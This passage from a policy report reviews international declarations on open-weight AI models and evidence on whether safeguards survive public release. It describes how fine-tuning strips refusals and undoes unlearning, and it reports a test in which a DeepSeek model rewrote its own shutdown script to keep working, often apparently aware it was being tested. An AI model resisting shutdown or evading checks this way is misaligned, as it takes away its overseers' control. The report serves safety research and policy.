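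The ministers proposed four labels. "Open Source AI with Open Data" comes with its weights, its code and all its training data, free of charge and under a licence that allows any use. "Open Source AI" may leave out data that the developer cannot legally or technically share, as long as the developer describes it in detail. "Open Weights AI" consists of the weights and the code needed to run them, under an unrestricted licence. If the licence limits how people may use the model, for example by banning commercial use, the label is "Weights Available AI".

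This would clear up some of the confusion over "open-source AI" that caused problems at the Beijing workshop. The sixteen releases that Mozilla examined would probably all fall under the last two labels, because none came with enough information about its training data.

But the labels don't help anyone judge how dangerous a release is, because the weights are public under all four and are all a person needs to remove a safeguard. The ministers acknowledged that governments should assess openness in light of "dual-use concerns", meaning that the same capability can serve peaceful and harmful purposes. They wrote that "future work would be needed" on risks such as malicious use, and attributed these risks to AI "that is not fully open". But a fully open model gives an attacker the same weights and the training code, so full openness cannot remedy malicious use, though it may help with accountability.

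### BRICS and China's action plan

The leaders of BRICS, a group of countries that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, agreed on their own AI statement in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. The group had eleven members by then, according to CADE's *BRICS Leaders Agree on Joint Approach to Technology, Finance, and Global Challenges*. The news agency Agência Brasil reported the statement as a call for open source (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*).

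The official text from BRICS is more cautious. The leaders "encourage open-source development", but "in line with national policies and priorities", so a member can keep its models closed without departing from the statement. They also limited their guidelines to non-military uses of AI. They argue for openness partly on safety grounds, because it allows researchers and organisations to "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" AI systems. The participants in the Columbia Convening had made much the same case.

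This statement has the most direct language on misuse of all the 2025 texts. The leaders want AI systems designed to enable "effective detection and prevention of misuse", and they list fraud, computer attacks, cybercrimes and data manipulation as examples. Developers of open-weight models would find this hard to achieve, because they cannot monitor private copies or stop users from removing safeguards. The leaders also encourage open-source development, but they do not discuss what should happen when it conflicts with detecting misuse. The danger they emphasise in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, is that a few actors might control it, and that concern is a reason to publish more.

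China presented its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) three weeks later, on 26 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan calls on "all parties" to act, but it is one government's proposal, and no other state signed it. The fifth of its 13 points covers open source. It proposes open-source communities that work across borders, "secure, reliable open-source platforms", and shared technical documentation. It also proposes a compliance system for open source and technical safety guidelines for the communities to follow.

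Those guidelines set the plan apart from the Western texts of 2025, which did not suggest separate safety rules for open-source developers. China also promised an open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources". A government could class a model with strong cyberattack skills as sensitive and cite this phrase to justify withholding its weights. But the plan does not define "non-sensitive", so the phrase might not restrict anything.

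The tenth point, on safety, includes timely risk assessments, different rules for different levels of risk, a system for testing AI, and shared information about threats. To counter "misuse and abuse", China suggests exploring ways to trace "AI services". The plan's main measure against misuse would therefore cover hosted versions of Chinese models but not those whose weights are published.

### From Shanghai to Wuzhen

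On the day China presented the plan, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, according to the state broadcaster 央视's *2026世界人工智能大会推动AI全球治理从倡议驶向行动* (2026). No other initiative from the summer of 2025 had produced anything as substantial as an organisation with member states.

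The members' obligations on open models are less clear. The broadcaster's report concentrates on help for developing countries, such as training places, a centre for AI applications and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. According to the report, people have downloaded Chinese open models more than ten billion times, which explains why China promotes open source so energetically. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, noticed more emphasis on risk than in earlier years, because the conference chair called for an emergency response system in a statement.

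China's planning agency and other departments issued a new action plan at the same conference, this time on cooperation and development. They promised to help build international open-source communities and to promote the sharing of general-purpose models, basic algorithms and tools. For safety, they offered to exchange information on cyber threats, cooperate on emergencies and guard against misuse (刘, 2026, *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》公布*). Like the 2025 plan, the new plan lists sharing and safety as separate actions, and it sets no test that a model has to pass before anyone shares it.

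The World Internet Conference released an 18-point initiative devoted entirely to open AI on 4 November 2026, at its annual summit in Wuzhen, in eastern China. Its Chinese title translates roughly as "Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open AI". An infographic that circulated on 9 November, 网信上海's *一图读懂｜全球AI如何“开源开放”？* (2026), made the initiative look like news of that day.

The World Internet Conference, which issued the initiative, isn't a group of states. Its page for the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes it as an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing. Its founders are the telecommunications association GSMA, two Chinese internet agencies, Alibaba, Tencent and the research institute Zhijiang Lab. About 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions came to Wuzhen, but attending a summit does not mean endorsing its documents. The official news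 agency's report on the closing day, *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会闭幕 达成多项成果共识* (唐, 2026), mentions no state or company that joined the initiative.

The 18 points fall under four headings: openness and development, security and trustworthiness, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit and inclusiveness. The organisers argue that computing power, data and talent are concentrated in a few countries and companies, which could create a new digital divide. They therefore call on countries to build shared pools of computing power and high-quality datasets, set up a seed fund for open source, and help Global South countries adapt open models to local needs, according to 金融界's *乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议 推动算力数据共建共享* (2026).

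The tension between sharing and safety came up in the discussions. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said that open source speeds up technical breakthroughs by pooling knowledge worldwide. Wang Jian, who directs Zhijiang Lab, one of the conference's founders, said that the global open-source community had yet to find the balance between collaboration and preventing risks (人民日报's *开源开放 共建共享* (2026)).

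### The Chengdu Statement

In 2026 the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) produced a text that both the United States and China back, unlike the texts described so far. APEC has 21 members, which it calls "economies" because Hong Kong and Taiwan are among them, and it works by consensus. At their 2025 summit in South Korea, its leaders adopted an AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030. APEC's digital ministers cited it as one of their guides when they met in Chengdu, China, on 23 July 2026.

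The official text from APEC (2026) has no list of signatures. The ministers issued it jointly, with China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, as chair. In paragraph 15, they note "the important role of trusted open-source approaches" and "encourage" APEC's members to "support" open-source work that comes with "strong security assurance", "while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property rights". The assurance is supposed to last "through development and deployment". They also encourage cooperation with open-source communities.

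The ministers "encourage" their own governments to support open-source projects, but this is not binding. A government that supports none has not broken its word. Neither has one that supports a model with no security assurance, because the ministers did not ask anyone to withhold support from such models. They asked nothing of developers. "Support" is also vague, and could mean a research grant, a government contract or a friendly speech. Elsewhere in the text, the ministers acknowledge that members take "different approaches" to AI policy, which gives each government a further reason to do as it likes.

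The phrase "strong security assurance" sounds more demanding. Engineers use "assurance" for evidence that a system meets its requirements, but the ministers did not say which requirements. They may have meant that the files are free of malicious code and that nobody tampered with them on the way to the user. They may instead have meant that the model has no hidden behaviour, which many American officials worry about in Chinese models, or that it won't help an attacker. A release can meet the first requirement and fail the last. For example, GLM-5.3 is good at finding ways into other people's computers, however securely it is downloaded.

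The ministers also did not say how strong the assurance must be. They referred to no standard, test or level of risk, and did not specify whether the developer may give the assurance itself or needs an outside laboratory. The word "deployment" raises a problem specific to open weights, because whoever downloads a published model deploys it, and the developer cannot assure anything about that person's computer. Read strictly, the clause would exclude almost every open-weight model, since users can remove the safeguards before they deploy it, but no government has read it that way.

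The ministers address misuse separately in the twelfth paragraph, where they acknowledge risks such as data breaches, online scams and "the deliberate misuse of AI". They focus mostly on scams. They call on members to promote innovation that addresses these risks and to exchange information, but they don't mention open models in that paragraph.

This vagueness probably made agreement possible. Washington can take "trusted" and "strong security assurance" as a warning about Chinese models, and Beijing can take the paragraph as support for the open-source approach in which it leads. The Americans also had less to object to than in Paris, because the APEC ministers presented AI mainly as a source of growth, kept cooperation voluntary and did not call for global governance. The next day, participants in an APEC forum on AI repeated the clause about security assurance word for word in APEC's *Statement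 on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) and praised "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches", a phrase that suits American policy.

SESEC's *China Hosts 2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* describes the Chengdu Statement as "a formal intergovernmental agreement", which makes it sound stronger than it is. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy, also reports that China's industry ministry later called for APEC members to recognise one another's standards and cooperate on monitoring risks, early warning and emergency response. The other members have not accepted these proposals. Common standards could eventually define "strong security assurance" if they covered what a model can do as well as how safely its files are transferred.

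### The texts compared

| Text and date | Who stands behind it | Words on openness | Words on misuse | Binding force | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, 11 February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission; not the US or Britain | "Open AI models", subject to national frameworks | Only risks to information integrity | Political promise | India summit, February 2026 |
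| Paris Charter, 11 February 2025 | Ten states, including France, Germany and India | Open models need "a resilient ecosystem" | General promise to prevent harm from "use and abuse" | Political promise with one deadline | Shared objectives due by 30 June 2025 |
| G7 Statement on AI for Prosperity, June 2025 | G7 leaders | Wider access to AI and faster adoption | None | Political promise | *Vision on AI Openness*, May 2026, also non-binding |
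| BRICS leaders' statement, 6 July 2025 | Eleven members | "Encourage open-source development" | Design should allow "detection and prevention of misuse" | Guidelines for non-military AI | Leaders "remain open to revisiting" them |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 26 July 2025 | China alone | Cross-border communities; open flow of "non-sensitive" resources | Risk testing; tracing of AI services | Proposal | Second plan and a 29-state organisation, July 2026 |
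| APEC Chengdu Statement, 23 July 2026, under the AI Initiative for 2026–2030 | Ministers of 21 economies, including the US and China | Support for models with "strong security assurance" | "Deliberate misuse" is a risk | Voluntary | Policy dialogues within APEC |
| Wuzhen initiative, 4 November 2026 | World Internet Conference, which is not a group of states | Shared computing power and data; a seed fund | A heading on security and trustworthiness | None | Too recent to judge |

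### Which promises could be checked?

A promise can be checked if an outsider can tell whether the government kept it. The Paris Charter's deadline is among the best in the table by that standard, because the ten governments either had a list of contributions and shared objectives on 1 July 2025 or did not. However, they never promised to publish the list. APEC's members committed to holding policy dialogues on AI at the plenary meetings of their digital economy group. Anyone can find out whether these dialogues take place, but they may not change anything.

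The G7's labels are easier to check than either. The ministers want anyone who calls a model "open" to state which components are available and under what restrictions. A user can download the release, read the licence and compare both with what was advertised. This check requires no government's cooperation and would work wherever the developer is based, including in China, which is not a G7 member. It would catch false advertising but not dangerous capabilities.

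Outsiders could check for several things promised in China's plans, such as the technical safety guidelines for open-source communities and the platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. The new organisation shows that a non-binding proposal can lead to an actual institution within a year if a government wants it and offers benefits to members. The Wuzhen seed fund would be just as easy to verify, but the organisers called on countries to create it without naming a donor, an amount or a date.

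The promises about misuse are the hardest to check. Nobody can establish whether the Paris signatories kept "addressing" risks to information integrity, or whether the BRICS countries are protecting one another against malicious uses. The Chengdu clause on security assurance would also be untestable, even if every member published everything it had done, because the ministers never defined success.

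To make such a promise checkable, governments would have to specify a test, what counts as failing it, and who must act on a failure. For example, they could agree that no developer on their territory will publish a model's weights until an outside laboratory has retrained the model for harmful uses and reported the results. An outsider could then ask to see the report. Governments made no such commitment to one another in these declarations, so any obligations developers have come from their own policies and domestic law.

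## Can safeguards survive once the weights are public?

If safeguards survived publication, governments could allow open models and still protect against misuse by requiring developers to build safeguards into the weights. Otherwise, the only reliable way to keep a dangerous model from attackers is not to publish it, a step that most signatories of the joint statements avoided discussing. People who agree about the benefits of openness and the severity of the risks can still disagree about policy because they disagree about whether developers can build safeguards that survive publication.

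The answer also determines whether developers need to retrain a model to be harmful and test that version before release, as the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends, or can test the model with its refusals in place.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards in any model's weights, so developers can only try to make this harder. Tamper resistance is therefore the amount of computing power, data and expertise an attacker needs to remove the safeguards. Researchers often measure it in training steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly.

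Some safeguards train a model to refuse certain requests, while others limit its capabilities. This difference explains many of the test results.

### Refusal training

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by pairing such requests with refusals in its training data, or by rewarding it for declining. They do this after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text. Whatever the model learned about viruses or software flaws during pretraining remains in the weights after refusal training.

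In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much ability a model's refusals hide. They tested models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families before and after removing the refusals. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (a parameter is a single weight).

The safety gap is how much a model's score rises when its refusals are removed. The score is the product of two measures. The first is the share of dangerous requests the model complies with, out of 1,111 questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The second is its accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge. Ideally, experts would check the model's answers to real questions about weapons, but publishing such a test would itself be dangerous, so the score uses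 these simpler measures.

In biology, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Once their refusals were removed, they complied with up to 95%. Their accuracy on WMDP hardly changed, so Meta's safety training had affected their willingness to answer but not their knowledge. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. At 95% compliance, the smallest would score about 0.52 on the combined measure of accuracy and compliance and the largest about 0.81, while most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. The safety gap therefore widens as models grow, but tests run with the refusals in place don't show this.

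The combined measure probably understates the effect of size. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so the smallest Llama's 55% is weak evidence that it knows much biology. But a model may do worse on truly dangerous questions than on harmless ones, in which case the measure exaggerates the danger at every size. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested only two families of models, both with fairly ordinary safety training.

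Removing refusals sometimes leaves the attacker with a worse model. Models whose refusals were removed by fine-tuning typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, although the drop was smaller in larger models. Another method, which needs no training, barely changed the quality of the answers.

Prime Intellect, a company that runs open models for customers, disclosed that an intruder had replaced its copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 53 hours in November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, the substitute refused almost nothing in safety tests but scored the same as the original on two capability benchmarks. A customer who checked only the model's capabilities would not have noticed the change.

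The intruder used altered weights that were already public. Misusing a model this way doesn't require the skill to remove its refusals, because once one person has removed them and published the result, anyone can download it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

### Removing knowledge after training

Training a model to refuse requests does not remove the knowledge behind the answers, so researchers have tried to remove that knowledge from finished models through a technique called machine unlearning. A developer collects one set of texts covering the knowledge to remove and another covering the knowledge to keep, then trains the model to do badly on the first set without getting worse on the second.

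Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, changes the model's internal activity. When a model reads text, each layer of the network produces a pattern of numbers. Circuit breaking trains the model to scramble the patterns that harmful text would produce and to preserve those for ordinary text. Developers can combine it with latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the internal patterns to bring out the unwanted behaviour and then train the model to resist the disturbance.

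These methods work well if nobody alters the weights. On some multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology, circuit breaking suppressed knowledge slightly better than filtering the pretraining data did. But Casper and colleagues report that attackers can usually undo even the best unlearning within dozens of steps of fine-tuning. In independent tests, no method has withstood more than several hundred steps. Inventors often report that their methods survive thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Part of this difference arises because each step uses several examples, but independent testers have also broken methods that looked durable in their inventors' experiments.

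A likely reason is that training at this late stage rarely changes the underlying knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. A little more training on a related task can restore a hidden ability.

Fine-tuning can also undo unlearning by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on WikiText, a collection of ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore unintentionally restore hazardous knowledge and then offer the model to its customers.

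Another idea is to teach a model false information about dangerous subjects, so that anyone who gets past its refusals receives useless instructions. O'Brien and colleagues tried two versions during training. In one, another AI model rewrote biology papers with errors a non-expert would not notice. In the other, it changed the texts beyond recognition. Neither version was clearly better than leaving the papers out, and training on the false texts often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the models picked up enough of the style of biology to guess better. Casper and colleagues add that teaching a model falsehoods tends to make it wrong about related subjects too, where it should be correct.

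### Tamper-resistant training

In tamper-resistant training, a developer simulates harmful fine-tuning before releasing the model, measures how much harmful ability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. After many rounds of this training, harmful fine-tuning should make little progress.

The main difficulty is that developers test safeguards against only a few kinds of attack, while an attacker can choose from many. Even an attacker who only fine-tunes the model can vary the data, speed and length of training, and small changes in these settings can defeat a defence that seemed solid. People also compress models to run on smaller computers or merge them with other models, and either change can weaken safeguards. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has yet studied compression or merging as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models.

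The limit of several hundred steps applies to these methods too. Some models have withstood repeated fine-tuning, but they usually lost considerable general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier testers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's other abilities. Developers have little reason to use a safeguard with these flaws.

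Casper and colleagues suggest that the method might be improved by rehearsing a wider range of attacks, continuing for longer, or starting during pretraining. They also think some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove deeply enough with any method applied after pretraining.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Pretraining data filtering removes dangerous material before training begins, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to train the model on the subject from scratch instead of recovering knowledge it already has.

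O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AISI and the University of Oxford tested this in August 2025. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data for comparison. For the others, the researchers removed text on biology that could be relevant to weapons, such as work on how viruses become more infectious. They filtered the topics covered by the WMDP benchmark, which experts had designed to be close to dangerous knowledge without being dangerous itself.

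The filter began with a list of suspicious terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the rest, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a less strict version, a small language model examined the suspicious documents from the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share discarded in that stage to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

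O'Brien and colleagues then removed the WMDP questions that other models could answer without reading the question. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format. The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. However, the filters removed a lot of harmless text and might have had effects that such tests do not detect.

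To test tamper resistance, the researchers fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, which took roughly 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best earlier methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary text did not restore any of the missing knowledge, because the models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

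O'Brien and colleagues do not regard 10,000 training steps as a high barrier, because someone with the equipment and skill to run a hundred steps can run several thousand more for little money. They think the main obstacle is finding good material to train on. Creating WMDP cost more than $200,000, so they estimate that a comparable collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert effort. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

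### What filtering cannot do

Another weakness of the filtered models can be exploited without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a research abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well on this "open-book" test because they could use facts in the abstracts that they had not learned in training. Many AI systems now search the web by themselves, so a user may not have to find the document.

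Circuit breaking helped here by making the models worse at using hazardous text they were given. A model with both protections therefore resisted more kinds of attack than a model with only one. But every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book test.

How serious this is depends on how much the model adds to the document. A person who can find the right paper can also read it without AI, and O'Brien and colleagues think the model would then offer limited extra help. That is probably true for a question with a one-line answer, but it is less convincing for a long project, where the difficulty is knowing which papers matter and how to combine them. Human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, and a model trained on a subject may likewise search better than one that was not. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large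 models.

Filtering also suits some harms better than others. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a developer can find and remove most of it. But a model's tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests does not depend on particular facts. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to prompt into toxic output than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs some examples of bad behaviour to learn to recognise and avoid it.

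The evidence for filtering in biology comes from small models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which had not been trained to hold a conversation or use tools. A larger model may learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses, or work it out from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues also mention that one version of filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They cannot tell why some attempts succeed and others fail, partly because companies rarely publish how much they filtered or how. Mistakes are also expensive, because a developer may discover one only after training and have to start again.

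Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien led *Deep Ignorance* and are also listed first on the later review, so the review does not independently support their experiment. But it does discuss other groups' results, including the failures.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering in cybersecurity

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to limit a much more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data before publishing the weights. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site summarising a Reuters report, adds that Moonshot also removed it from the reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks where a model tries different approaches and receives a reward for success. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general programming skill while making it worse at finding and exploiting software flaws. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability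 in new Kimi model*, connects the decision to growing fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking.

The company compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
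| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material made the released model fail twice as many tasks as the unrestricted version. But the unrestricted version had gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. The released model made the rest of the gain without the material Moonshot had removed, so most of the improvement in hacking seems to have come from better programming and reasoning in general, which no developer wants to filter out.

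The scientists who met in London in April 2026 recommended filtering for biology and delay for cyberattacks, and this result supports that choice. Casper and colleagues likewise leave open whether filtering can limit abilities as closely connected as attacking and defending software.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would push the limit of what freely available models can do in cyberattacks. On Moonshot's own test, the released model met this aim by scoring below DeepSeek's open model, which the unrestricted version would have outscored. The released model apparently lost little ability in ordinary programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, but only the unrestricted version's score on the same test could show exactly how much it lost.

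Moonshot's method is also probably easier to undo than that of O'Brien and colleagues. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Removing attack material from later training cannot erase what the base had already learned, and K3 could solve a third of the tasks. The 81% is also the score of the model as Moonshot trained it, and someone who fine-tunes the published weights on hacking tasks may recover some or all of the difference. Fine-tuning a model of this size would take a lot of hardware, but the training material is easier to find than in biology. Public databases describe known software flaws in detail, and a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked.

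### Withholding part of the model

A developer can keep control by publishing only part of a model. In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The user cannot run the whole model alone, so the developer can still refuse service or end the service altogether.

Each token a language model writes has to pass through all its layers, so the two computers have to exchange data for every token, which makes a split model slower than one that runs in a single place. The hidden part also has to stay secret, and attackers can try to reconstruct it from the data exchanged or train a substitute that behaves the same way. Casper and colleagues report that they can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model. Researchers do not know how much harder this becomes in large models, or how much a developer would have to withhold. Withholding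 more improves security but makes the product more like an ordinary closed model.

Two other methods give users the complete weights in a form they cannot freely use. Hardware locking ties a model to approved chips, so that it cannot run on other hardware or after it has been changed. This requires specialised equipment that many users of open models do not have. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with data that stays encrypted. A developer could publish an encrypted model and remain the only one able to encrypt requests to it. Current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has.

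None of these counts as an open-weight release in the usual sense, because the user still depends on the developer or on approved hardware. They are more promising as temporary steps in a staged release, when a developer wants to watch how people use a model before publishing it fully.

### Filters shipped beside the weights

A developer can also release filters with the model, like those a hosted service uses. Ready-made filters are very useful to a hospital or school that wants a safe service, but Casper and colleagues consider them trivial to disable.

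Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives an idea of how much depends on such protections. DeepSeek, which released the model on 13 August 2026, commissioned the assessment for a fee agreed in advance but had no say in the tests or the findings. Concordia AI tested the model through an online interface, with and without DeepSeek's guardrails (additional protections around the model).

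The testers first tried to get past the model's refusals with prompts they adapted as they went. These prompts lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of harm. The guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest improvement in biology. The model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models with the guardrails on, but broke safety rules much more often without them. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested, but Concordia AI warns that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk".

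The most widely reported result concerned loss of control. The model worked in an environment containing a script that would shut it down once it finished its task. It rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

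These percentages do not predict how often the model would resist a shutdown in normal use, because it often seemed to recognise that it was in a test and might behave differently when it has no such suspicion. Faisal reports signs of this recognition in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs. The public summary also does not give the number of cases, so the difference between 12% and 40% is hard to interpret precisely. Concordia AI found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, which makes a real escape less likely.

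In the shutdown test, unlike the misuse tests, the user did not ask for the behaviour. A company that runs the model for its own work has good reason to leave a filter on. The risk is that it never installs one, so developers could prevent some accidents by publishing good filters and making them the default.

### What researchers still cannot measure

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, and several concern measurement. Researchers have no standard way to test a safeguard against tampering. Some measure attacks in steps, others in tokens, money or effort, so claims that one defence outlasts another can be hard to check. Results also depend on how well the testers carry out the attack, so a failed attack may mean that the safeguard is strong or that the testers chose the wrong settings. Trying every combination would be too expensive,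 and nobody knows which attacks testers can safely leave out.

Developers had also published very little about testing their models against tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under harmful fine-tuning before release. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues had found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their models with the safeguards removed. Both groups had to rely on what companies disclosed, so they could have missed tests that were run privately.

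Hugging Face hosts so many altered versions of published models that it struggles to find those that violate its rules, and testing each one for what it could do after tampering would take enormous computing power. Some researchers are therefore trying to trace where models come from. They can hide an identifying watermark in a model's weights, or compare two sets of weights to see whether one was derived from the other. These methods cannot stop anyone from misusing a model, but they could help an investigator identify which release an attacker started from. It is still difficult to make a watermark that is both hard to notice and hard to remove.

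### Casual and determined users

Refusal training, unlearning and published filters deter only casual misuse. They stop someone who downloads the official version and gives up when the model refuses a dangerous request, but not someone who looks for an altered copy, and they barely delay anyone who can fine-tune a model. They are still worth having, because most people use models as they come and many harmful requests are impulsive. But a regulator should not treat them as a reason to consider a dangerous model safe to publish.

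Tamper-resistant training makes safeguards somewhat harder to remove. It may stop an amateur who only knows how to follow standard instructions, but a skilled attacker can change the settings and try again without the developer knowing.

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data is the only safeguard for fully published weights that has withstood thousands of steps of retraining. The evidence comes only from small models and one area of biology. Within those limits, filtering can stop people who know how to fine-tune a model but lack the scientific expertise to assemble the missing material. A well-funded group with its own biologists could collect that material, train the model on it and supply further documents during use. In cybersecurity, Moonshot's much less thorough removal left most of the dangerous ability in place even before anyone tampered with the weights.

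Withholding part of a model could stop a well-funded attacker if the withheld part were large enough and the developer's servers stayed secure, but the model would then not be open-weight. When all of a model's weights are public, no current safeguard has been proven to stop a determined user with money, experts and time.

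## How much risk does publishing the weights add?

No current safeguard in published weights reliably stops a determined attacker, so the extra harm from a release depends on what the attacker could have done without the model. Both sides of the dispute over openness mostly accept this, but they disagree about what to compare a release with and who has to prove that it is safe or dangerous.

### The argument, premise by premise

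*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out the marginal-risk argument in the form most people now use. Most of its 25 authors were academics, but a few worked for Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models.

They start from the premise that most of the harms people fear from open models already exist. Criminals sent fraudulent emails and pasted faces onto pornographic photographs long before they could download a model. Society also has defences, and many of them work however the attacker made the material. A spam filter can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. Some of the harm that people do with an open model would therefore have happened anyway. Defenders also adapt to new threats, sometimes by using the same models. The effect of a release is therefore a difference:

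marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

For one kind of attack, the expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average damage. The numbers in this example are invented, and each successful attack does $1 million of damage:

| Invented case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successful attacks | Expected harm |
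|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $20 million |
| Release, defenders do nothing | 1,200 | 3% | 36 | $36 million |
| Release, defenders also use the model | 1,200 | 2.5% | 30 | $30 million |

If defenders use the model, attacks cost $30 million a year, of which only $10 million is due to the release. If defenders used it well enough that only 1.5% of attempts succeeded, the release would reduce the annual cost of attacks by $2 million.

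The added risk depends heavily on which models would be available without the release. If an equally good model is already free to download, the extra 200 attackers already have access to it, and the new release adds almost no risk. If a rival would publish an equal model four months later, the release adds only four months' worth of the difference, about $3.3 million.

The formula also covers rare disasters, but nobody can fill in the numbers. If a release raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, it would add ten expected deaths a year, and no experiment could detect the change.

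Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for studying a misuse of open models: name the threat and the likely attacker, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, present evidence that open models make things worse, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. They checked seven published studies, each on a different misuse, and found that six were incomplete. An incomplete study can still be right, but it does not establish that open models add risk. Two years later, Tse and colleagues reported that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

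Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had required some skill, whereas anyone can use an open image model fine-tuned on a particular person, and many such models run on a laptop. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had used open models for it successfully. They said this second judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

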